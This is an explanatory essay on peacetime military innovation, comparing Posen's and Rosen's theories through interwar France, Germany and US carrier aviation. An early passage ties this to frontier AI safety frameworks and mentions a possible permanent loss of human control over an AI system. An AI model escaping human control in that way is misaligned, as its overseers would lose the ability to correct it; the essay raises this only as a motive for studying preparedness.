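# Peacetime military innovation as evidence on whether organizations can learn without a crisis

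## What would show that a military had learned without a crisis?

Peacetime military innovation is major change in how an armed force fights that happens while it is at peace. Political scientists and historians have studied it closely since the 1980s, partly because armed forces seldom carry out the activity they exist for. A hospital treats patients every day and can see from the results whether its methods work, but an army may go decades without a serious war. During that time it has no reliable test of its weapons, its organization or its ideas about fighting, and a wrong guess about any of them can lose the next war.

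Barry Posen, a political scientist whose 1984 book *The Sources of Military Doctrine* did much to found the field, explained why military exercises prove little in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. Armies almost never move a full corps of two or three divisions just to see what goes wrong when so many people move at once, because it costs too much. Truly realistic training kills soldiers, and a volunteer force can tolerate few such deaths. No exercise supplies an enemy who is clever, determined and trying to kill the participants. Posen granted that war games and manoeuvres had improved a great deal, but he suspected that an honest comparison of what planners believed before the Kosovo war with what happened in it would show how much they could not have known.

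In peacetime, armies lack combat feedback, meaning evidence from actual fighting about whether their methods work. Their evidence from the last war becomes outdated as civilian industry produces new technologies, governments acquire new adversaries, and societies change their minds about how many casualties they will bear. Posen inferred that the better a force is at deterring war, the less certain it can be that it knows how to fight one. Errors can have serious consequences, as in 1967, when Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a day.

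Officers in this position have good reason to value a stable doctrine, a force's agreed account of how it will fight. One example is the US Army's AirLand Battle of the early 1980s, which combined the ground battle with strikes on Soviet reserves far behind the front. When war begins, units that have never fought must act together amid fear, bad information and broken plans, and a shared doctrine helps each of them guess what the others are doing. "An agreed poor doctrine may be preferable to none at all," Posen wrote of an organization about to enter a war. Suzanne Nielsen gives another example of this caution in *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010). Commanders whom the heavy M1 tank protected in the Gulf War of 1991 may be slow to give it up for lighter vehicles that rely on less proven technology, since their soldiers will suffer if the new idea is wrong.

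Without feedback from combat, neither conservative officers nor reformers can show that the method they favor would work, so resistance to change is weak evidence that a military has failed to learn. Change is also weak evidence of learning, because even a vigorous reorganization may prepare a force for a war that never comes.

People who prepare for risks from advanced AI are interested in this record because they face a similar lack of evidence. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may publish a safety framework, which is a set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards it must have in place. The gravest harms these rules address, such as a permanent loss of human control over an AI system, have not happened, so nobody has seen whether the safeguards work against them. Smaller incidents provide some evidence, as border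 skirmishes do for an army. If large organizations change only after a disaster, they will not be properly prepared for the first one, which may be too large to recover from. It is therefore important to know whether some militaries have prepared well for a kind of war they had not yet fought and, if so, who made them do it.

### What counts as innovation

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the main rival to Posen's account, the political scientist Stephen Rosen defined innovation as a change in how one of a service's primary combat branches fights, or the creation of a new branch. Carrier aviation is the standard example. *Unmaking modern strategy* (The World, 2022) recounts that the British navy had the first aircraft carrier, HMS Furious, in 1917, but that working out how to use such a ship took much of the next two decades. Carriers were at first expected to spot for battleships' guns,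 but experiments at sea, war games and the urging of naval aviators led the U.S. Navy to treat them as mobile airfields.

Reform means doing an already accepted task better, without changing what the force is for or how it expects to win. Nielsen studies a reform in this sense. Between the Vietnam War and 1991, the US Army overhauled its training, personnel policies, doctrine and equipment, but its core task remained high-intensity conventional war and it created no new combat branch. She warns against treating reform as less consequential than innovation, because improvements in several areas can reinforce one another.

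Adaptation happens during a war, in response to what a military learns from the fighting. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko describes how Ukrainian units took up commercial drones to offset Russia's numerical advantage after the full-scale invasion in 2022. Adaptation and innovation can overlap. In February 2024 Ukraine made its unmanned forces a separate branch, which is an innovation by Rosen's definition, even though it grew out of wartime adaptation.

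Scholars have never agreed on where these lines fall. In 2006, Adam Grissom sorted the field's work into four schools. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, notes that all four focused mainly on change directed from the top, and that Grissom called for more work on change that starts lower down. In a 2022 article summarized by The World, Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck defined military innovation broadly, as changes in the conduct of warfare that a military designs to increase its ability to generate power. They include the mass conscription of revolutionary France, which enlarged the supply of soldiers and is hard to describe as a new way of fighting for any one branch.

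The choice of definition determines which cases a theory has to explain. Rosen's definition includes the aircraft carrier but excludes the US Army's recovery after Vietnam. A broader definition could include that recovery, which would add a lot of evidence that uniformed leaders can improve their own organizations, since Nielsen credits them with most of the Army's improvement. Including what small units improvise in the field would shift the balance towards wartime cases.

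Rosen's narrower definition of innovation is more useful for studying learning without a crisis, because innovation in his sense is much closer than reform to the situation of an institution preparing for a danger it has never faced. An army can measure the progress of a reform by standards it already trusts, such as how fast its crews load or how well its brigades manoeuvre, but to innovate it must also replace some of those standards. In peacetime it must do so before any battle has shown that the new ones are right.

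Another merit of his definition is that it does not require the change to succeed. In practice, much of the field has reserved the word "innovation" for changes that made a force fight better, which leaves out the failures. Studying only successful peacetime innovations can show that such innovation is possible and perhaps how it happened, but not how often militaries tried and got it wrong. An institution deciding whether to rely on foresight needs to know both.

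### Where change starts

A military can change after a crisis, meaning a defeat, disaster or serious loss that exposes its failure. It can also change without a crisis, either because outsiders demand it or because its own officers conclude, before anyone tells them, that the next war will be different from the last.

Failure is the most common internal explanation for change that Nielsen finds in the literature. Rosen objected that failure may simply lead to more failure, because a beaten army can know that something went wrong without knowing what to do instead. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, whom Nielsen also discusses, thought that performance below an organization's own standards, even well short of disaster, may be enough to start a search for something better. An inspection or exercise can reveal such a shortfall in peacetime, and if officers then act on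 it, the initiative comes from within the military.

A rival's rearmament is harder to classify, because the response can be imposed on a military from outside or begin within it. Ministers may see the threat and order their generals to respond, or the generals may see it first and start changing their own force. A historian therefore has to find out who acted on the threat.

A change may also have several sources, as it did in the US Army of the 1970s. Vietnam had been a crisis for the Army, and books of the time carried titles such as *Crisis in Command* and *The Death of the Army*. Outside pressure came from the decision to end conscription, which Richard Nixon had announced as a candidate in 1968. In Nielsen's judgement, that decision owed more to his relationship with the electorate than to any wish for a better army. Yet the programme of reform came mostly from within the Army, above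 all from its new Training and Doctrine Command. What prompts a change can therefore differ from what determines its content, and an account that explains one may not explain the other.

Posen and Rosen both think that militaries can change before a war. Posen took his cases from Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, and Rosen's American cases include amphibious warfare, carrier aviation and the use of helicopters to move troops. They disagree about who must start the change. Posen thinks it takes civilian intervention, in which political leaders override or redirect a military's choices about how it prepares to fight. These leaders often have the help of a maverick, an officer at odds with his service's leadership. Rosen thinks it takes respected senior officers, and he doubts that mavericks have the authority to change much.

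A peacetime innovation alone is therefore compatible with either Posen's or Rosen's account. Choosing between them requires knowing whether officers had begun the work before ministers asked for it, who controlled the money and the appointments, and whether either group would have made progress without the other. If Posen is right, an organization can learn without a disaster but still needs an outsider who is able and willing to push it. On Rosen's view, it may learn without outside pressure, provided that the right people are already in senior posts.

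### What a convincing case needs

A case that shows a military learning without a crisis has to meet four conditions, and few cases clearly meet them all. The change must have come before the war that tested it, must not have been a reaction to the military's own defeat, must have lasted, and must have worked in that war.

Timing is hard to judge because an innovation has no single date. The chapter *Military innovation in peacetime* (1996), in a volume edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, asks how long it took to get from a vague vision of a better way of fighting to a capability that a force could use in combat. Rosen's cases suggest two decades or more. He dates American amphibious warfare from 1905 to 1940, entirely before the United States entered the Second World War. His dates for carrier aviation are 1918 to 1943, so its last years fall during the war. The World notes that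 it became clear only after the fighting had begun how much the reach of carrier aircraft mattered against the big guns of battleships. The helicopter's dates, 1944 to 1965, span the Korean War. A fair way to apply the condition is to look at the trained units, equipment and experienced officers the force had on the first day of the war, and to give much less weight to far-sighted memoranda.

The rule against counting reactions to a military's own defeat excludes the US Army after Vietnam, or at least makes it a weaker case. Yet the Army turned back to preparing for a possible war in Europe against a very capable adversary, rather than learning to fight the kind of war in which it had just failed. Critics complain that it let its knowledge of counterinsurgency lapse. Defeat seems to have made the Army more open to change without determining what it changed to, which is roughly what one would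 expect from Rosen's objection.

A military can also learn from another country's war. General William DePuy, a leading figure in the Army's reforms, studied the heavy losses of the 1973 October War in the Middle East and concluded that the battlefield had become far more lethal. An army that changes because of a foreign war has still learned without a crisis of its own, but its case is somewhat weaker evidence because the lesson came from combat. An institution facing a danger that nobody has yet met cannot learn this way.

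The change should also last, a condition that has had less attention than it deserves. Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble* (2026), observes that militaries often spend heavily on a major change and soon decide that it did not solve the problem, and that most scholarship stops at adoption. The US Army took up Active Defense in the 1970s and had replaced it with AirLand Battle by the early 1980s. Counting adoptions would give two successes. Lasting does not prove that a change was good, since armies can keep a bad idea for a long time, and dropping a mistaken doctrine before a war is itself a form of learning. Durability still matters because a change abandoned before the war arrives cannot have prepared anyone for it.

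Performance in war, the remaining kind of evidence, ought to be the best but is often hard to interpret. The US Army did very well in the Persian Gulf in 1991, but it had prepared for a much stronger enemy on another continent, so the victory was at most a partial test of those preparations. Observers also disagreed about why it won. Some, including William Perry, attributed the scale of the victory and the low losses mainly to technology; Nielsen replies that this leaves out the qualities of the organizations that were able to use it. Some peacetime innovations have never been tested in war. Magula's cases include Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, and Atlas, the Air Force's intercontinental missile. Both were built for a nuclear war that has not happened, so whether either would have worked as planned is unknown.

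## Why did Barry Posen expect militaries not to change without outside pressure?

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tried to explain why France, Britain and Germany prepared so differently for the Second World War. He compared whether their doctrines were offensive, defensive or deterrent, how well they served the government's political aims, and how innovative they were. He tried to explain each of these with two theories, which he combined to argue that militaries seldom change without outside pressure. Organization theory, which concerns how large bureaucracies behave, led him to expect that a military left to itself would keep fighting in the way it already knew. Balance-of-power theory, which concerns rivalry between states, led him to expect that a growing foreign threat would bring in political leaders to make it change.

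### Why a military left alone stays as it is

Large organizations depend on routine. Supplying a division in the field is too complicated for its officers to plan from scratch each day, so an army divides the job among specialists and gives them procedures that let them rely on each other. *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018), a US Army officer's dissertation, describes how such procedures become habits that limit what the organization can do differently.

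Posen added that militaries have a motive to resist change, because people who run organizations dislike uncertainty, which makes it hard to plan. Officers have more to fear from uncertainty than most. In his lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, Posen called military organizations fragile. Each of their technologies needs people to fuel, arm, repair and direct it, so a breakdown in one part quickly affects the rest. Navies also depend on a few very valuable ships, and Japan lost four carriers in a single day at Midway. Innovation temporarily increases this uncertainty because units have to give up part of the old method before they have mastered the new one, and a war may start before then.

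Officers want autonomy for a related reason. Politicians decide what money and missions a service gets, and officers can neither predict nor control those decisions. Unlike a doctor, who can move to another hospital or country, an infantry officer has only one possible employer, so he has strong reasons to want his service to be large, rich and free to run its own affairs. Secrecy helps to protect that freedom. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bomber force, worked hard to keep its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials. Posen thought that such secrecy, which has a real purpose against an enemy, also served to fend off "meddlers at home."

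Outsiders can use an argument among officers over how to fight as an opening to interfere. Officers therefore prefer to settle their quarrels in private, which makes it hard to debate an innovation properly. Armies also cultivate obedience and loyalty, because a commander who loses contact with his subordinates in battle needs to trust that they will still try to carry out his wishes. But Posen warned that loyalty easily drifts into conformity, which also makes debate harder. He also thought that officers' attachment to the weapons and branches of their last great success could bias them against new proposals.

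Posen largely accepted the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that militaries adopt better weapons fairly readily but have much more trouble making the changes in doctrine, tactics and organization that those weapons call for. In the US Army between the wars, for example, advocates of the tank wanted a separate corps for it, while the infantry insisted that the tank's job was to help foot soldiers advance. Changes that involve two services are harder still. When General DePuy was working on Active Defense, he decided that changing the Army was difficult enough and in effect left the battle beyond an agreed line to the Air Force.

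These premises imply that peacetime innovation should be rare. In *Predicting Military Innovation*, the RAND researchers Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) used the argument to forecast that militaries will normally fail to innovate unless they have recently suffered a major failure or civilian leaders force them to. Drawing on other organization theorists, they added that a military may also innovate when it has money and people to spare for experiments. This fits awkwardly with the first condition, recent failure, because organizations with spare resources are usually successful.

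Posen's argument applies even to intelligent officers who care only about winning, because they too have reason to prefer a familiar method to an untested one. Appointing more public-spirited generals would therefore weaken the resistance to change but not remove it.

### Why a foreign threat brings civilians in

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no authority above states protects them, so they have to find allies or improve their own forces. Even political leaders with no interest in tactics therefore have a reason to examine their military closely when an enemy grows stronger, a major new technology appears, or defeat becomes more likely for some other reason. In quiet years, they can leave doctrine to the soldiers with little apparent harm. Once the danger is serious, they will no longer tolerate a doctrine that suits the army but doesn't protect the country, and they intervene.

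Some states have more incentive to innovate than others, and a country that feels safe has little. Isaacson and colleagues, drawing partly on Posen, list the states most likely to innovate as those that feel very insecure, those that have no allies to rely on, and those that want to overturn the existing order by force and so need an army that is ready to fight.

Civilians who intervene seldom know enough to design a doctrine, and the senior officers who do are the ones resisting. Posen's solution was the maverick, an officer who can tell a minister what the service's leaders will not, and to whom the minister can give the rank, money and protection that his superiors would deny him. Gallo complains that Posen left this figure vague. Posen said little about what mavericks want, what they can do inside a service that resents them, or how a politician protects them once they have broken ranks.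 The gap is serious because the maverick is supposed to supply the expertise that the intervention depends on.

Posen found that when the threat is low, civilians leave the military alone and organization theory gives the better predictions. When the threat is high, civilians intervene and balance-of-power theory does better. Gallo quotes him as judging balance-of-power theory a "slightly more powerful tool" overall.

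The United States after the Cold War fits the low-threat half of this finding. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, recounts how General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed to shrink the armed forces by a quarter without altering their structure or doctrine. Other military leaders disliked the cuts but accepted them to avoid more fundamental changes, and for more than a decade they jointly resisted civilian attempts to change how they fought. Posen would not have expected civilians to intervene in such safe years. They did try, but without an urgent danger to support their case, they failed.

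Combining the theories makes Posen's argument hard to disprove, because organization theory can explain a military that stagnates and balance-of-power theory can explain one that changes. Someone can test the argument only by measuring the threat before looking at the outcome. A military that innovated in safe times without outside pressure would then count against Posen, and so would a government that saw a grave threat and let its military stagnate. France in the 1930s looks very much like the second case.

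### France and the methodical battle

The French army came out of the First World War victorious and convinced that firepower decided battles and that infantry who attacked without enough of it died in large numbers. Its doctrine between the wars was the methodical battle. Senior commanders planned an attack in detail and massed their artillery before it began. Infantry and tanks then advanced a short distance to a line fixed in advance and waited there while the guns moved up and the staff prepared the next bombardment. In defence, commanders expected to contain a breakthrough by moving reserves and artillery to meet it. Junior officers were supposed to keep to the plan and let headquarters react to surprises.

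This was a reasonable way to use hastily trained conscripts on a battlefield like that of 1918. It also met the need for predictability that Posen describes, because everyone knew where everyone else should be. But it worked only if the enemy moved slowly enough for headquarters to learn what had happened, decide what to do and get orders to the front. In May 1940 German armoured units crossed the river Meuse and kept going, and French headquarters repeatedly issued orders for a situation that no longer existed. Posen estimates in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes that the Germans needed about six weeks to finish off the better half of the French army.

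France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many of them were better armed and armoured, so a shortage of equipment does not explain its defeat. It spread a large share of its tanks among the infantry to support the step-by-step advance. Brodie's point about weapons and doctrine fits this case almost perfectly.

In Gallo's summary, Posen argues that the French army pursued this way of fighting because civilians did not intervene. Organization theory explains why the army did not change on its own. It had won its last war, so no failure forced its leaders to rethink, and they kept the method that had brought them victory.

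France had a maverick in Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, who published a proposal for a professional armoured force in 1934. The politician Paul Reynaud argued for it in parliament the following year, but the army's leaders opposed it and parliament turned it down. Reynaud was not then in the government, so he could not be the patron that Posen's theory requires. Even a maverick with a good idea evidently needs the support of a politician who has power over the army.

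Posen has more difficulty explaining why French ministers did not intervene. Germany announced its rearmament in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland, on the French border, in 1936. According to his theory, a threat of that size should have led ministers to intervene in the army's affairs. One possible explanation is that France hoped to fight beside Britain and other allies, and a state with allies has less need to transform its own forces. Another is that a defensive doctrine suited French foreign policy, so ministers saw nothing to correct. Both are plausible, but they weaken the prediction, because a high threat would then lead to intervention only if a state had few allies and its ministers already suspected that the doctrine was wrong. The political scientist Elizabeth Kier traces the doctrine partly to civilian decisions about conscription. If she is right, it is misleading to say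 that French civilians stayed out of it.

### Germany: what Hitler added to Seeckt's army

Posen saw German armoured warfare as the opposite case. Hitler wanted to defeat stronger coalitions quickly. Many senior generals had doubts, but he backed Heinz Guderian, who argued for massing tanks in their own divisions, with motorized infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up. The first three panzer divisions appeared in 1935, two years after Hitler took power. Germany seems to have been a dissatisfied state with a civilian leader willing to override his army and a maverick officer to advise him.

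Hitler did influence the army. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, a discussion of Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the 1940 campaign, credits Hitler's intervention with the adoption of Erich von Manstein's plan to cut off the Allied armies by sending the main German armoured force through the Ardennes. Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, had at first opposed it. But Germany had already been at war for months, and Hitler was choosing how to use existing armoured divisions. His choice is little evidence of who had made those divisions possible in peacetime.

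Much of that work began well before 1933. Starting in late 1919, General Hans von Seeckt, who soon became head of the army, had several hundred officers in dozens of committees study the war Germany had just lost. He wanted to know which situations nobody had foreseen before 1914, how well prewar ideas had worked in them, and which problems were still unsolved. The manual that followed in the early 1920s called for movement, close cooperation between infantry, artillery and other arms, and initiative from junior commanders. It discussed tanks and military aircraft even though the peace treaty forbade Germany to have them.

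The historian Robert Citino, who used German and American archives and studied the army's autumn manoeuvres, concludes that Seeckt, General Wilhelm Groener and Colonel Oswald Lutz carried out a thorough reform that laid the groundwork for Hitler's rearmament. Lutz's role matters for Posen's argument because he later ran the army's motorized troops with Guderian as his chief of staff, so Guderian had a senior protector inside the army before Hitler became one. The best-known story of Hitler's enthusiasm, in which he watches a demonstration of small armoured units and exclaims that this is what he needs, comes from Guderian's postwar memoirs, and Guderian had good reason to present himself as a lone visionary.

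The German doctrine Posen wanted to explain also may not have existed in the form he described. In a preface quoted in Quarterly Review, Günter Roth calls it a myth that the German high command planned and carried out the 1940 campaign as a "Blitzkrieg." Historians now tend to describe German methods as an older tradition of mobile warfare combined with 1930s technology, which would mean that no civilian needed to impose a new doctrine.

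Hitler decided how big the armoured force would be and how soon it would exist. He broke the treaty limits, funded rearmament on an enormous scale and favoured the panzer divisions when others would have given them less. Without him, the army might have had very few tanks with which to carry out its good ideas. His contribution was substantial, but much smaller than the one Posen's theory assigns to civilian intervention, since the army had already worked out most of the ideas itself.

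Germany developed its doctrine of the 1920s in response to a crisis. The army had lost a world war, the victors had dissolved most of it, and its officers were explicitly studying what had gone wrong. The doctrine is therefore not a clean example of learning without a crisis. The armoured divisions are a more mixed case. They were formed some sixteen years after the defeat, under a new government with new aims, but they put into practice a doctrine that the defeat had helped to produce.

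Even so, defeat did not determine the content of that doctrine, any more than Vietnam did for the US Army. Many German officers told themselves that politicians had betrayed an undefeated army, and they could have used this as an excuse to change nothing. The committees also had successes to draw on, such as the small assault units that had broken into Allied trenches in 1918. The French studied the same war and drew nearly opposite conclusions. Defeat, and a treaty that abolished the old mass army along with many of the careers built on it, probably made German officers less attached to their old ways. Organization theory predicts this, so the German case does support Posen, but it supports a different half of his argument from the one he used it for.

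### Whether a threat can do the work of a disaster

In balance-of-power theory, a country can act before it suffers a loss. Ministers can see a neighbour rearming from its budgets and parades, and they can count foreign bombers before an attack. In Posen's account, civilian fear can therefore push a military to change without a defeat.

French leaders faced the threat but left their army's way of fighting alone, and the German army had rebuilt its doctrine after a catastrophe. That leaves British air defence, the third of Posen's cases, as the main evidence that outside pressure can change a military without a crisis. The period also made innovation easier. Gallo cites Harvey Sapolsky and his co-editors, who argue that the Second World War was essentially a continuation of the First and that interwar militaries were finishing experiments with tanks and aircraft that they had begun in combat.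 Officers in the 1930s were preparing for a war unlike the last one, but they had already seen early versions of its main weapons in use.

Posen's theory gives very little reason to expect change when leaders cannot see a threat. Leaders intervene in response to the danger they perceive, so even if the actual danger is large, they will behave as they do in safe times and the military will keep its routines until something fails. The theory distinguishes only between high and low threat, so its prediction is less clear when leaders disagree about the danger. Presumably much depends on who wins the dispute. Officers who oppose a change can look for allies among the politicians who doubt the danger, and ministers who believe in it may use up their influence proving that it exists, with little left for deciding what to do about it.

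The French case also suggests that a visible threat can make leaders act urgently and still leave them guessing about what to ask for. French ministers knew that Germany was dangerous but could not easily see how it would fight. Knowing that an enemy is strong is not enough to choose among forts, alliances, more conscripts and armoured divisions.

Civilians may well guess badly. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Gallo discusses, argued that the person who proposes a change sees its benefits clearly and leaves the organization to deal with its drawbacks later, while those inside feel the drawbacks at once and find the benefits remote. He thought only the head of the organization was well placed to weigh both. When President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take up counterinsurgency, it obeyed his order without making the change he wanted. It gave the job to its Special Forces, whom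 the rest of the Army regarded as marginal, and kept preparing for conventional war.

Mavericks are supposed to solve this problem, but they do so only partly, because a minister who cannot judge a doctrine may be no better at judging between its critics. Services contain many officers with unorthodox ideas, most of which are probably bad. Hitler chose well when he took Manstein's side against the high command in 1940, but later in the war he also overruled his generals to forbid retreats that might have saved whole armies.

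Later research has also weakened the claim that civilians must intervene. Gallo counts five changes in US Army doctrine between 1945 and 2001, only one of them in wartime, and judges that three fundamentally redefined how the Army meant to fight. He finds four major civilian interventions in the US military over the past century. Three changed its organization, and the only one aimed at doctrine, Kennedy's, failed. This is strong evidence that intervention is unnecessary, although all three fundamental changes came during the Cold War, when the Army had a powerful enemy. The RAND study also supports this conclusion. Isaacson and colleagues tested their hypotheses on Israel, North Vietnam and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay. They kept serious external threats as a useful indicator and recent failure as a possible one, but did not include civilian intervention. They had only three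 cases, all successful, and called their framework preliminary.

Foreign threats, then, seem to matter more consistently than civilian orders do, perhaps because officers can judge a threat for themselves. But Posen acknowledged in a 2016 article that militaries may also write doctrine to match what civilians appear to want, to reduce the risk of direct intervention. Outside pressure of this kind would leave no order in the archives, so a historian might be unable to tell whether a general changed his doctrine to forestall intervention by politicians or because he thought the old doctrine would lead to defeat in the next war.

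## How did Stephen Rosen explain changes led by senior officers in peacetime?

Rosen explained peacetime innovation as a change in which faction of officers runs a service. Posen had looked outside the service for someone to make officers give up a familiar method they had good reasons to keep. Rosen agreed that armies and navies resist change, but he thought it a mistake to treat a service's officers as if they all wanted the same thing. In his article "New Ways of War" (1988), and at greater length in *Winning the Next War*, he described a service as a political community whose factions disagree about what the next war will be like, and therefore about what kind of officer should be in charge. Battleship captains compete with aviators, and infantrymen with helicopter pilots. Innovation takes a long time because a service picks its admirals and generals from people who joined twenty or thirty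 years earlier.

### From a changed world to different admirals

Rosen's explanation begins with a structural change in the security environment, meaning a change in economic, political or technological conditions that neither the service nor its rivals can do much about. This is broader than the foreign threats in Posen's theory. When the United States took the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, for example, it acquired territory thousands of miles from its main naval bases, and a war there would pose new problems whoever the enemy was. Rosen found little connection between innovation and good intelligence about likely opponents, and he found that tight budgets did not make innovation harder.

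Senior officers who notice such a change have to work out a theory of victory, Rosen's term for an explanation of what the next war will look like and how officers must fight to win it. A naval aviator of the 1920s, for example, needed a claim such as that fleets would strike each other from beyond the range of their guns, and that the side whose aircraft reached the enemy's carriers first would control the air over the battle. The belief that aircraft would be useful at sea was too vague to count.

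Such a theory has little effect until it changes officers' daily work. Rosen used the term "critical tasks" for the work that puts the theory into practice and by which a service judges its officers. A gunnery officer made his reputation by hitting distant targets. If carriers were going to decide battles, the Navy had to start valuing people who could launch and land many aircraft quickly, a skill that had never helped anyone's career.

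The promotion pathway is the step Rosen cared about most. Ambitious young officers look at where a speciality leads before they choose it. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, noted that after the First World War most junior officers who wanted naval careers considered which specialities were best for advancement, and many tried to keep their professional risk low. If aviators can expect to rise no higher than commander, talented people will avoid flying, and those who do fly will never sit on the boards that decide what the Navy buys and whom it promotes. The pathway therefore has to reach senior command. Once it does, the last step is mostly waiting while officers trained in the new method rise and those trained in the old one retire. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, pointed out that outdated weapons and officers often stay in place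 during this wait.

Special pay or a new job title is not enough to meet Rosen's standard. Haelig counts the incentives that the US Air Force offered to pilots who moved to drones, and its two new career fields for drone operations, as new pathways. These are at most a beginning by Rosen's standard, which depends on whether drone officers eventually run the Air Force.

The officers who start the process need to have succeeded under the old rules. A lieutenant who takes up an unproven speciality is risking his career on a superior's promise, and he has more reason to believe that promise if it comes from a widely respected admiral. The admiral's colleagues are also less likely to suspect that he is promoting a fad because he could not succeed at anything else.

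The interwar US Army suggests what happens without such protection. In 1920 Dwight Eisenhower, then a young officer, published an article arguing for faster tanks with a larger role in battle. He later recalled that the chief of infantry told him to keep such ideas to himself or face a court-martial. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, concluded that the Army's promotion system then did nothing to encourage the talented officers who could have changed it.

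### Why outsiders cannot supply the promotions

Although the president nominates American military officers and the Senate confirms them, civilians in practice choose only a few people at the top and approve lists that officers have drawn up for the rest. From 1916, boards of admirals selected naval officers for promotion to commander, captain and rear admiral. A secretary of the navy could reject a board's list, but he could not tell which of several hundred lieutenant commanders had mastered a new kind of work.

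Rosen's main argument against civilian intervention is that civilians can order a service to innovate but cannot readily decide who will command it in twenty years, and officers know this. A minister may be gone in three years, and a captain who has built his career around the minister's favourite project will then face a promotion board whose members never liked it. Orders to innovate are also usually vague enough that a service can formally comply while carrying on as before. Rosen therefore gave civilians the secondary role of funding, protecting or speeding up innovations that officers have already begun.

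Rosen had even less faith in mavericks. Posen's maverick gets his influence from a politician, but he gets it by going around his superiors, so he loses the trust of the officers he needs to persuade. Rosen's example was Billy Mitchell, the US Army general who argued that bombers had made battleships obsolete. In July 1921, Mitchell's aircraft sank a captured German battleship in a test off Virginia. In 1925 he publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence, and an Army court-martial convicted him. Mitchell made air power famous, but Rosen thought he also hardened the services' resistance to it.

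A new way of fighting needs several hundred trained officers and a supply of replacements. A minister could still promote a maverick over his colleagues' objections, as Posen suggests, but one general cannot provide those officers if everyone below him can see that his supporters do not get promoted. In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen attributed the appeal of such shortcuts to pessimism about bureaucracies, which had encouraged the hope that "a small group of talented individuals" could replace them.

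### How American naval aviators reached command

US naval aviation is Rosen's best case, and the idea behind it came from a mid-ranking officer. Van Tol credits Lieutenant Commander Henry Mustin, who ran the Navy's flight school at Pensacola from 1915 to 1917. Mustin, a gunnery expert, first wanted aircraft to help battleships correct their fire. By 1917 he was proposing that aircraft attack enemy ships themselves, flying from a special vessel that could launch and recover them. He discussed this with William Sims, later president of the Naval War College, and with other officers who went on to hold influential posts. In Rosen's account, senior officers do not need to come up with the ideas themselves, but they must recognise a good one and make it safe for others to work on.

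William Moffett did most of this. He had commanded a battleship and held the Medal of Honor for his part in the 1914 landing at Veracruz, but he was not a pilot. When Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in July 1921, Moffett became its first chief, and he stayed until he died in an airship crash in April 1933. The bureau bought the Navy's aircraft, paid for research on engines and landing gear, trained its aviators and had some say in their promotion. Van Tol thinks Moffett's long tenure mattered a good deal. It gave him credibility with Congress and with the General Board, the senior officers who advised the secretary of the navy on what ships to build. It also allowed him to protect officers with new ideas and influence the promotion of junior officers.

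Moffett's problem was that the Navy's first pilots, who had learned to fly around 1911, were all still too junior ten years later to command a large ship. If the Navy waited for them, its first big carriers would go to captains who knew nothing about aircraft. A new qualification, naval aviation observer, let older officers qualify through a short course without becoming pilots. Moffett took the course himself in 1922. The qualification gave the aviators some senior allies at once, and gave those allies a reason to care about the future of flying.

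He also resisted a separate corps for aviators, which some of them wanted. Officers in such a corps might have been promoted by people who understood their work, but they would have had little claim to command ships or fleets. Most aviators therefore went on doing ordinary tours aboard ship, which kept them eligible for the posts that led to the rank of admiral.

Captain Joseph Reeves supplied the new critical task. He had headed the tactics department at the Naval War College, where war games had suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air together. He qualified as an observer, and in 1925 Moffett had him sent to the experimental carrier *Langley* to test the idea with the fleet's aircraft squadrons. Landings took too long, so Reeves had crews push each aircraft forward as soon as it landed and raise a wire barrier behind it to protect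 the parked aircraft from the next one coming in. Within a few years, *Langley* went from operating about a dozen aircraft to around forty. Deck crews could now practise and time this work and compete at it, and the Navy had a way to tell a good carrier from a bad one. By 1926 it regarded *Langley* as an operational unit.

In late 1925 a presidential board under the banker Dwight Morrow recommended that aviators hold aviation commands. Congress passed a law in June 1926 that reserved command of carriers and seaplane tenders for aviators and observers, and command of naval air stations for aviators. (Van Tol dates the law to 1925.) *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the Navy's first large carriers, entered service in 1927, so every ambitious captain could now see that he had to qualify as an aviator or observer to command one of the most impressive ships in the fleet.

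Several officers learned to fly late in their careers. Ernest King learned in 1927, at the age of 48, took command of *Lexington* in 1930 and succeeded Moffett at the bureau in 1933. William Halsey qualified as a pilot in 1935, in his early fifties, and was then given *Saratoga*. The original pilots resented these latecomers, who had taken few of the risks and were getting the best jobs. But the latecomers had some stake in aviation, and they filled the senior posts until the pioneers were old enough to take over. John Towers, who had learned to fly in 1911, became chief of the bureau in June 1939.

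This closely matches Rosen's chain, including its pace. The last step was still incomplete when war came. The promotion pathway had already given the Navy its carrier captains, but the admirals took a few years longer. At Midway in June 1942, aviators commanded all three American carriers, but the admirals leading the carrier forces, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, were not aviators. Van Tol dates the mature concept, in which carriers act as an independent force against targets at sea and on land, only to 1944. By then Marc Mitscher, a pilot since 1916, was leading the fast carriers in the Pacific.

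Van Tol also found little sign that, after the exercises of 1929 to 1931 had shown large carriers to be useful in several roles, anyone worked on how to use many of them together. Rosen's account does not easily explain this. Although a treaty limited the number of carriers available for experiments, the War College could have studied the question in games, and Reeves could presumably have asked it to when he became commander in chief of the US Fleet in the mid-1930s. The idea seems to have developed more slowly even with a convinced sponsor in the highest post afloat. Perhaps the Navy had by then done what it could with the aircraft of the day, since van Tol notes that the bombs of the 1920s could not sink large ships and that torpedo attacks were close to suicidal.

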